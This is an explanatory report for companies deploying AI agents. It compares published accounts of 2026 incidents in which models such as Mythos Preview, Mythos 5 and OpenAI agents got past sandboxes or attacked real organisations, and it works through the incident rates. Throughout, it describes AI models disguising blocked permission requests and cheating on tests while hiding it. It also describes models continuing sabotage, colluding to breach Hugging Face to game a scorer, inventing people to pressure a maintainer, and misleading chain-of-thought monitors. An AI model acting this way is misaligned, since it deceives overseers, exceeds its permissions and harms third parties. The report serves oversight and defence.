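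The Nelson Mullins note is careful, but it leaves out some facts that a security team would want. In one incident, Claude Code's auto mode blocked a model's request for higher permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate and then tried to disguise the request. The note doesn't mention that auto mode blocked the second attempt as well, which Anthropic reports in the card. It also omits the patched sandbox that held and the footnote about what the model did not reach.

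Nelson Mullins also leaves out context about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. The firm reports that the model once appeared to submit a worse answer on purpose to avoid looking suspicious. It does not mention that the model had found the correct answers by using access it was not expected to use, or that the answer it submitted also came from cheating. Anthropic did not consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model seemed to be hiding the cheating rather than its ability. A buyer worried about cheating would check the agent's work, whereas hidden abilities would be a reason to distrust the supplier's test results.

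The Institute for Security and Technology's article on loss of control, published eight days later, also draws directly on the card but is written for policymakers. It repeats the point that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. It omits the fact that the escape was requested, as well as the advice to users, which policymakers needed less.

It does include a finding that most of the other texts missed. Before letting staff run Mythos Preview as an agent on internal systems, Anthropic held it back for a 24-hour review by a small group. The review found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and Anthropic went ahead. It discovered the most concerning behaviour only later, while monitoring the model in real use. According to the card, the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a very large number of sessions to see them. The automated tester also could not easily simulate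 very long sessions convincingly, and a small group of people could not reproduce the variety of tasks that the whole staff would set. The Institute concludes that oversight should depend less on testing before release and more on gradual roll-out, live monitoring and incident handling. The same lesson applies to a deployer's own trials, because a two-week pilot with a few careful engineers will probably not reveal a rare but harmful behaviour.

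The Institute also goes further than the card on sabotage. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview a record of work in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research, and asked it to carry on. It continued the sabotage more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, and often hid what it was doing. The article infers from similar tests by the UK AI Security Institute that attackers would have "the upper hand" in slipping malicious instructions past users, which might be true, but these tests do not establish it. Anthropic cautions in the card that such a test is "not a direct proxy for deployment behaviour", because it is unclear whether models would meet such a situation in normal use. The model never started sabotage itself in tests where none was already under way, although Anthropic warns that it may have recognised those as tests.

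### Agents already inside the company

The security vendor Netskope sells a service that inspects companies' network traffic. *The Mythos Moment* (2026), by Netskope's chief executive, Sanjay Beri, discusses the model's hacking only briefly and turns to a more mundane risk. In its hypothetical example, an employee installs an assistant that summarises email, arranges meetings and updates customer records. The assistant works under the employee's name and permissions and connects only to services the company has approved, so nothing looks wrong. But confidential data is flowing to an agent that the security team has never reviewed, a problem no software patch would fix.

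Beri suggests three questions for a security team. How many AI services received traffic from the company's network last week, and what data went to them? Do the company's data controls cover what staff type into AI tools and what the tools return, or only the files staff upload? Which of the company's applications have agents switched on, and under whose identity does each agent work?

He does not cite the card, but its findings support asking his third question. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was most likely to try to bypass a restriction when it lacked access its task required, or when an outage or bug got in its way. When it lacked the credentials for a messaging or code-hosting service, it sometimes searched for them among the resources it could reach. A company that knows which identities and credentials an agent can reach can remove the ones the agent doesn't need. Netskope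 recommends the kind of product it sells, and a tool that watches network traffic would detect little of an agent deleting files on a laptop. But the questions are useful even to companies that don't buy from Netskope.

These texts give different estimates of how much time companies had. KPMG expected attackers to have comparable abilities within 12 to 18 months. Beri wrote that such abilities would spread within 6 to 18 months, and attributed the forecast to Anthropic. Forvis Mazars estimated that comparable public models were 3 to 22 months behind. KPMG and Forvis Mazars gave no source for their figures. All three forecasts were mainly about other developers' models or attackers. A company that planned its own AI controls around any of them would have been late, because Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards, in June.

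The research company Forrester covered that launch in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), which calls Anthropic's safeguards a control that customers depend on but don't operate. Anthropic decides what Fable 5 will refuse or redirect and how sensitive the filters are, and it can vary these settings by customer. In April, for example, it used classifiers to monitor the Mythos Preview partners for misuse but did not block their requests, so that they could do defensive work. Forrester concludes that a company still needs its own controls for anything it wants to detect or prevent. For coding agents, it recommends a sandbox and "least agency", which means giving an agent only the freedom its task requires.

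Of the consultancy texts, Forrester's comes closest to Anthropic's April advice. It recommends a sandbox but leaves out the incidents, so readers don't learn that models had escaped weak sandboxes while a patched one held. Knowing this would help them judge how good their own sandbox needs to be.

Forrester also warns that a company that has decided against Fable 5 may still end up using it, because any of its software suppliers can switch to the model overnight. To manage this risk, which the card could hardly have covered, Forrester advises companies to treat suppliers that use the model as more critical, assess them for AI risks and write AI obligations into their contracts. It also warns that Anthropic keeps all prompts sent to these models and the answers they return for 30 days, even when a customer has an agreement that nothing will be stored. This may matter more to a hospital or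 law firm than anything in the alignment assessment.

Forrester makes two minor errors. It warns of "silent model downgrades" after explaining that Fable 5 notifies users when it passes their question to a weaker model. A team that believed the warning might build a detector it doesn't need. Forrester also links the 30-day storage period to a White House order from about the same time, and suggests that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility". But by Forrester's own description, the order is about developers sharing models with the government before release and doesn't mention customers' prompts.

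### Ties to Anthropic

In 2026 KPMG, PwC and Deloitte all had commercial alliances with Anthropic, which clients reading their advice about Anthropic's models would want to know. A firm that earns money by helping clients adopt Claude might prefer to describe the danger as coming from outside attackers, which is how KPMG Canada described it.

But nothing in the deck shows that an alliance influenced it, and its content has a simpler explanation. In April clients were asking about attackers, few of them could get access to the model, and advice on patching leads to consulting work no matter who made the model. Forvis Mazars, which is not one of the three firms, left out the same test and advice. KPMG's error about the scaling policy slightly flatters Anthropic, because it presents a business judgement as compliance with a rule, but anyone summarising in a hurry could have made it.

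Independence from Anthropic does not guarantee accuracy either. VectorCertain states that it has no affiliation with Anthropic, but its press release is the least reliable of the eight texts. Beri's article is measured, even though he writes of "continued collaboration with Anthropic".

### Testing a claim of 100%

VectorCertain sells SecureAgent, a product that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks any that look dangerous. In its April release, the company announced that SecureAgent had stopped all 831 sandbox escapes in its tests. It presented the Mythos sandbox test as the event the product could have prevented and as "the exact reason Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release". The claim about Anthropic's reason repeats a mistake some reporters had made, and the release relies on two of their articles and does not list the card among its references. The company also combined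 the escape with a separate incident, in which the model hid its edits to some code, and called the result a "compound threat" that only SecureAgent detected, although SecureAgent played no part in either incident.

The test itself consisted of 1,000 scenarios, of which 831 were escape attempts and the other 169 were legitimate operations. A clean record in a limited number of trials doesn't prove that a product never fails. The Clopper–Pearson method, which VectorCertain itself uses, shows how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. If the product misses a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% range is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

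(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

With no misses in 831 attempts, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.44%, or roughly one miss in every 226 attempts. The result is consistent with a product that stops every escape attempt, and also with one that lets through four in every thousand. If the test had run to 1,000 attempts without a miss, the limit would have been about 0.37%.

VectorCertain advertises a success rate of at least 99.65%, at a confidence level of 99.7%. That figure covers 5,857 attacks across all seven kinds of threat the company tested, including credential theft and log manipulation. For the 831 sandbox escapes alone, the same method and confidence level give a minimum of about 99.2%. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer interested in sandboxes.

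Even that number applies only to attempts like those in the test. VectorCertain generated its scenarios with Claude, and scenarios from a single source may resemble one another. If so, the 831 scenarios provide less information than the formula assumes. The formula also treats each attempt as a random draw from the same pool, but a real agent can try something else each time it is blocked. The company's chief executive said the test had covered "exactly this sequence", meaning the escape, the email and the posting, 831 times, but by the company's own breakdown, only 142 of the 1,000 scenarios involved multi-step escapes.

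The release calls the results "independently validated" but cites VectorCertain's internal testing as their source. Its section on independent confirmation relies on a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. According to VectorCertain, the benchmark measured how well AI models could break out of containers, a common kind of sandbox. The benchmark is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show whether SecureAgent solves it.

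Checking an agent's actions before they run, as Claude Code's auto mode also does, is still a sensible control, and a company could reasonably buy such a product as one of several layers of protection. The danger is that the company will believe the 100% figure and give an agent access it would not otherwise have allowed.

The release's false alarm rate is also misleading. SecureAgent wrongly flagged six legitimate operations, and VectorCertain divides these by all 1,000 scenarios to get a rate of 0.60%. But escape attempts cannot cause false alarms, so the six should be divided by the 169 legitimate operations, which gives about 3.6%. This matches the release's own figure elsewhere that SecureAgent correctly allowed 96.4% of legitimate operations. If a company's agents carried out 1,000 legitimate operations a day like those in the test, its staff would have to deal with about 36 false alarms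 instead of the six they had been led to expect. They might well respond by loosening the rules.

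## When is an "escape" a failure of the model, and when of the test set-up?

The sandbox test in April harmed nobody outside Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises, with the usual product safeguards switched off. OpenAI's case was a sandbox escape, while Anthropic's began with a misconfiguration. A deployer who confuses the two may fix the wrong thing.

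### OpenAI's models and the working barrier

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service that fetched it for them. According to OpenAI's full technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, also took part.

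The test set-up also contributed. The tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to get a passing score and used the software service as a message board to leave notes for one another. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' messages and reasoning on its premises for six days in total. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them all apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the whole group cheat.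 Mostly they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI later explained that its scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

### Anthropic's models and the open connection

Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems during exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude searched for its fictional target, found real companies instead, and used basic techniques to get in.

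The three models in Anthropic's July report responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional one, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It had reasoned beforehand that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. The third, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that it had broken into a real system.

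Anthropic judged at the time that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.)

### Two opposite mistakes

The day after Anthropic's report, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reported in Fortune that the models "broke out of what was supposed to be an isolated testing environment". Further down, the article explains that a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable and that Claude thought it was still in the simulation. This explanation is accurate except that it attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, whereas Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A week later, The Next Web (2026) wrote of "the summer's run of AI models that broke out of their test sandboxes",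 which groups models that used an open connection with models that defeated a barrier.

Claude didn't have to break anything to get out of the sandbox, so a stronger sandbox, though worth having, wouldn't have helped here. A deployer who thinks Claude broke out will want one anyway, but would do better to test whether the connections it believes are closed really are, including those its contractors manage, and to tell the agent which systems it may touch. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had said what was in scope.

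Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* could lead readers to the opposite mistake. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported that their models got out because of an error by Irregular. For OpenAI, this is true of a different case from the Hugging Face incident. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test at Irregular, because of a misconfiguration and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. (The same post covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on.) OpenAI added a note that these cases were separate from the Hugging Face incident, but a reader who had only seen headlines about that incident would probably assume Engadget was referring to it.

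That reader would audit the company's network settings, find them in order and stop there. OpenAI's settings did deny its agents direct internet access, but the agents got out through a shared internal service they were allowed to use. A company that understood this would treat anything its agents can reach as a possible exit. It would keep those services patched, limit what they can connect to, and make sure someone would notice unusual traffic. That reader's mistake is probably the more serious of the two, since an audit that finds nothing wrong looks like proof of safety.

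### Meta and Moonshot

A Meta spokesperson confirmed on 5 August that one of Meta's models had also hacked another company during testing. The spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the testing company, according to a news report reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. Irregular told Reuters that it was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta's spokesperson and Irregular therefore agree on the cause.

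The model's identity is less certain. The AI Incident Database entry *Muse Spark 1.1* notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed that this was the model involved, but a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) states that Meta itself disclosed it. A company using Muse Spark 1.1 should treat the identification as likely but unconfirmed.

In the Moonshot case, unlike the others, the model did not break into anything. The security firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a sandbox that blocked most websites but not the code-sharing site GitHub. Instead of solving the task, the model downloaded the published answer, according to the Frontier report quoted in Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Frontier had built the sandbox with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect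 software. The Institute responded by pointing to the responsibilities of those who use Inspect, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

Frontier's chief executive took the episode as a sign that Kimi lacks the internal guardrails that other models have. Supporting that claim would require running other models in the same leaky sandbox. American models had also done worse that summer when they found an open connection.

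| Case | How the model got online | What it did there | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Defeated working barriers | Broke into Hugging Face and used exposed logins elsewhere | OpenAI, Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues |
| Anthropic at Irregular | Open connection | Broke into real organisations | Anthropic |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Open connection | Broke into a real website | OpenAI, citing Irregular |
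| Meta at Irregular | Open connection | Exploited a flaw in another company's systems | Meta's spokesperson, Irregular |
| Moonshot | One site left reachable | Copied a published answer | Frontier Security |

### OpenAI's account, from July to August

Hugging Face first reported the break-in on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but that the company did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and explained that they had exploited an unknown flaw to get online. The post's title mentions only the companies' cooperation on a security incident, so a busy reader would have learned more from the Axios headline, which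 attributes the breach to an OpenAI model.

The next day, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) distinguished what the models could do from what they chose to do, which few other accounts that summer did so early. Earlier benchmarks and expert assessments had suggested that leading models were capable of such an attack, so their capability was not very surprising. Their choice to use it to cheat on a test was a separate and very important matter.

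Other details came slowly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information and that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI added seven points to its post on 28 July. It stated outright that the test had provided no direct internet access, named the software with the flaw, and disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on other services. An update on 29 July named the outside firms and researchers helping with the investigation. In Fortune that day, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's update with a much fuller account from Hugging Face, the victim. Still, a security team could have learned from the seven points that the incident was not a simple misconfiguration.

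OpenAI's first post said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI gave a fuller chronology at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights from it that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's team had noticed suspicious activity on its own, but only on 19 July, six days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

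The full report of 26 August added that an internal team had seen instances of forbidden internet access, and an agent using the message board, in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way out within days.

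Intermediaries picked this up quickly. Fortune (2026) listed OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among its main takeaways, and the security advisory firm IANS went further with the headline *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). On that reading, blame could also lie with the people who saw the warnings, not only with the model or the test set-up. OpenAI's own report supports this reading, which is useful to deployers because they cannot retrain a model but can decide in advance who is allowed to stop an agent. It doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone, though. OpenAI found that during training its research model had increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

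OpenAI placed each update, with its date, at the top of the original post. Dubach, who followed these changes, argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they are not a sign that reporting failed, because a dated correction shows what the company knew and when. The updates also help deployers, because a security chief who returns to an old link will see that the account has changed.

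### Anthropic revises its diagnosis

Anthropic also had to correct itself, starting with the number of incidents. Its July search had missed a group of test records, and in August, while preparing material for METR, it found a fourth incident dating from January. A much wider search of about 481 million records turned up no others of similar severity. Anthropic reported this after August in an alignment assessment, published as a separate post.

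The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, most strongly supports those who blame the set-up. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so the task was impossible. It tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways to finish and broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

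More importantly, Anthropic corrected its diagnosis. It now saw two faults in the models, recklessness and "biased reasoning" (reading the evidence in whatever way let them carry on), and no longer thought that a faulty test had simply misled them. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

One experiment shows why it changed its mind. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had seen during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps. The model could recognise the real internet, but it mostly failed to when that would have meant abandoning its plan.

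A more hopeful finding from July also looked weaker. Anthropic had stressed that its newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, and Nolan repeated this. When researchers re-ran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about one run in twenty. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been luck.

Nolan's article and a client alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reflect the July account. Nolan reported that Anthropic regarded the problem as mainly one of test management. Lowenstein Sandler counted six test runs in three incidents and warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Neither text was wrong when it appeared, but readers who never saw the later assessment would still have the old count from the alert or the old diagnosis from the article.

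### Changing the model or the set-up

There is a good case for blaming the set-up. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It had told its models to attack something, wrongly told them they were offline, and not said which systems were off limits. Realistic details are normal in such exercises, so a target that looks real is weak evidence that it is real. Models from three developers went wrong in tests run by the same company, which suggests a common cause outside the models.

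The opposing argument is that an open connection explains how a model reached a real company, but not why it continued once it had reason to think the company was real. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number to register an account, which few people would mistake for part of an exercise. The Hugging Face agents are an even clearer case, because many of them wrote that they were attacking an outside company and continued anyway.

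Anthropic's later experiments allow a rough test of both arguments. Some kept the situation fixed and changed the model, starting from the point where Mythos 5 had decided to publish its malicious package. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of re-runs, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. The set-up therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, since researchers chose a moment when that model was known to have gone wrong, and each re-run covered only one step. The newer models were also not always better, as Opus 5 almost never held back when given the research model's situation.

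Other experiments kept the model the same and changed the situation. With no changes, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of re-runs. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Further evidence that its target was real raised how often it said the target might be real, from about 11% to 88% at one point, but made it no less likely to proceed. It abandoned that route only when it was told unambiguously that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

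Both the model and the test set-up contribute to escapes, and their relative weight varies by model. Opus 4.7 mostly needed clear instructions about what was forbidden. Mythos 5 became less likely to follow even a clear rule as it kept working. When researchers reminded it to stay within the named systems, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three steps earlier. Good instructions at the start of a long job help, but a deployer should not count on the agent still following them hours later. Deployers also need limits that hold even when the agent ignores its instructions, such as permissions and network rules.

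### What the product safeguards would have caught

OpenAI argues in its report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. It gives three pieces of evidence:

- **Filters for dangerous hacking requests.** OpenAI says these would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers.
- **The product's harness and system prompt**, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives. In preliminary experiments, these could cut the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its usual level.
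- **Auto-review**, an option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second model checks actions that need higher permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

The first claim is the least informative for most companies, because their agents do not work on hacking tasks. The second is more relevant, but OpenAI is inconsistent about which product it tested. It names Codex when making this claim, but elsewhere in the same report and in its summary post, it attributes a similar reduction to the ChatGPT harness. A company that runs the model in its own harness cannot assume it will get the same benefit. The third is the easiest to act on because customers can turn auto-review on, but those who leave it off lack a protection that OpenAI relies on. Wijk and colleagues did not check any of these claims, which were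 outside the scope of their study.

Anthropic's later tests of the first three incidents mostly support its July claim about its product safeguards, with one exception. The filters in Fable 5 would have stopped all three, largely because the instructions were obviously about hacking. Auto mode, Claude Code's check on each command, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, which Anthropic thinks would have been enough. But it would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because Anthropic had told auto mode to allow legitimate hacking exercises.

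Both developers also tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. OpenAI's agents tended to be open about what they were doing, which helps a monitor that reads reasoning. A deployer cannot rely on that openness, and would be safer having the monitor judge the actions both with and without the agent's explanation.

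Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. But it found a related problem in simulated software and data tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or crossing the sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models on this test, but its chart shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%. The chart is therefore more useful than the description to companies that still run agents on Sonnet 4.6.

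## What happens to the numbers?

Between July and September 2026, the number of incidents in which Anthropic had found Claude breaking into real organisations rose from three to four. The rate implied by Anthropic's figures fell by a factor of about 2,500, from one in 47,000 records (three in the first 141,000) to one in 120 million (four in the later 481 million). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had widened its search. The wider search took in many tests unrelated to hacking, along with training environments and the logs of helper agents, where a break-in was probably much less likely, so the drop is not evidence that Claude had become safer. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) also counts the six test runs involved, which makes the July rate one in 23,500.

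All these rates are arithmetically correct. To use one, a reader has to know which set of runs, completions or scenarios it is a share of. The reader also has to know whether the events happened in real work or in a test, whether the testers built the scenario to provoke the behaviour, which safeguards were on, and how serious the events were. A company that gets one of these wrong can misjudge its own risk by a factor of several hundred.

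### Five bypasses a day

The requested escape in April's sandbox test was a single event, so it has no rate. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that the model got round a restriction in under 0.01% of completions and concealed what it had done in under 0.001% of interactions. It warns that these rates may differ in other deployments.

A completion is one output from the model, and an agent working through a long job produces a great many of them. Suppose a company has 50 programmers whose agents each produce 1,000 completions a day, which makes 50,000 in all. At 0.01%, that comes to five bypasses a day:

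50,000 × 0.0001 = 5

Anthropic's figure is "under" 0.01%, so five is an upper limit, but only for work that resembles Anthropic's, done by the same model under similar monitoring. A company whose agents lack many of the permissions they need could see more than five, because the model was most likely to try a bypass when it lacked access that its task required. Anthropic can also count only the bypasses it detected, so the true number could be higher even at Anthropic.

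The concealment rate is measured per interaction, and an interaction usually contains many completions. If the company's 50,000 daily completions average 50 per interaction, it has 1,000 interactions a day. At a rate of 0.001%, it should expect at most one case of concealment every hundred days. Someone who mistakenly applied the rate to completions would expect one every two days.

A company can also use the card's rates to work out how large its own trial would have to be. If bypasses occurred in 0.01% of completions, independently of one another, a pilot of 5,000 completions would have a 61% chance of containing none. The company would need about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

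A board might reasonably dismiss a rate of 0.01% and worry about five bypasses a day, but neither figure is much use without knowing how serious the bypasses are. An agent may reword and run five blocked commands without harming the company, yet do serious harm with one borrowed administrator password.

### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. The Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

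Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, chance could easily have shifted the figure, and the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%.

At first sight, 8.2% is some 800 times as high as the card's 0.01%, but a run is much longer than a completion. If each completion has a chance *r* of containing a bypass, and completions are independent, the chance of at least one bypass in a run of *k* completions is

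1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ

With *r* at 0.01% and a run of 1,000 completions, this comes to about 9.5%. So a model that met the card's ceiling could still misbehave in nearly a tenth of runs that long. The comparison can't be taken further, because the Institute counted more serious acts than most bypasses and tested under very different conditions.

The 8.2% is also an average over seven models, and hardly any buyer will be running all seven. The Institute published enough detail to separate them:

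| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

A company using Mythos 5 that relied on the average would badly underestimate the rate for its own model, which is more than twice as high. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, which is weak evidence about any one model but might still make a company using one feel safe.

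The intervals are also narrower than they should be. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. The Institute says most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

The Institute built the exercise to measure hacking skill, not to provoke misbehaviour. But it deliberately gave the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and never told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation. The Institute stresses that customers cannot buy these models in the configurations it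 tested, and that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Some intermediaries passed these details on carefully. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gave the 19 actions, the 10 runs and the 122 runs together, and explained that the agents had not broken out of a sandbox. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported the missing safeguards, the open internet access and the lack of explicit prohibitions.

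The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reported the 19 actions alongside the 122 runs. Both numbers are right, but dividing one by the other gives 16%, nearly twice the actual share of runs with such an action, because several actions happened in the same run.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) is the title people see when someone shares a link to the article, on the site Auton AI News. The article describes five known cases at three AI companies and doesn't count ten victims. The only ten in it is the Institute's ten test runs, which someone writing the title probably mistook for organisations. The headline on the page is about agents that "Broke Out of Test Sandboxes", and the article cites the Institute's figure in support, although the Institute had written that no agent escaped. Cross also tells readers that "These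 weren't edge cases", which is hard to defend, at least for the Institute's runs. As with Anthropic's July incidents, a tighter sandbox would not have helped, because the agents already had internet access.

Rates also go out of date. In late September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The low rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in the table is therefore a poor guide to its successor.

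### How "up to 32%" became 32%

Siren, Anthropic's November 2026 test in weakened sandboxes, differs from both of these because its scenarios are, in O'Rahilly and Kaviani's words, "deliberately tempting". The test covers more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandbox environments. Depending on the model, Anthropic's newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%.

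Two days after Anthropic published the results, Cross (2026) put the highest of these rates in the headline of an article, *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*. The summary that search engines display also leaves out "up to" and reports escapes "in 32% of scenarios". This makes the result for the worst of the recent models, in scenarios chosen to tempt it, look like the average for AI agents in general. The article begins by attributing the figure to "Even well-constrained Claude models", although Anthropic had deliberately loosened the constraints. Readers who continue can correct most of these impressions, because Cross later gives the full range and the low misuse rates and says that the models ran without the standard product safeguards.

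The 32% comes from tempting scenarios, in which the sandbox has a gap and something useful lies beyond it. To apply it to its own agents, a company has to multiply it by the share of their jobs that fit this description. Nobody has published that share, but suppose a company's agents do 1,000 jobs a day and one in 500 fits. That makes two such jobs a day, and the agents would reach outside the sandbox in about two jobs every three days. A manager who took 32% as the average for all jobs would expect 320 a day.

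A company can also lower that share by patching its sandbox and giving agents the credentials they need, so that fewer jobs resemble Siren's scenarios. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures cut reaching outside by up to 96%, but that reduction applies to the other factor, the 32%. By Cross's account, the cuts ranged from 68% to 96%, which would lower the 32% to somewhere between about 1.3% and 10%.

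The same article contains another 96%, which measures something else. When Anthropic replayed the small group of cases that ended in misuse, auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched the restricted material in 96% to 100% of them. This result doesn't show how often auto mode would stop the other trips outside or interrupt legitimate work.

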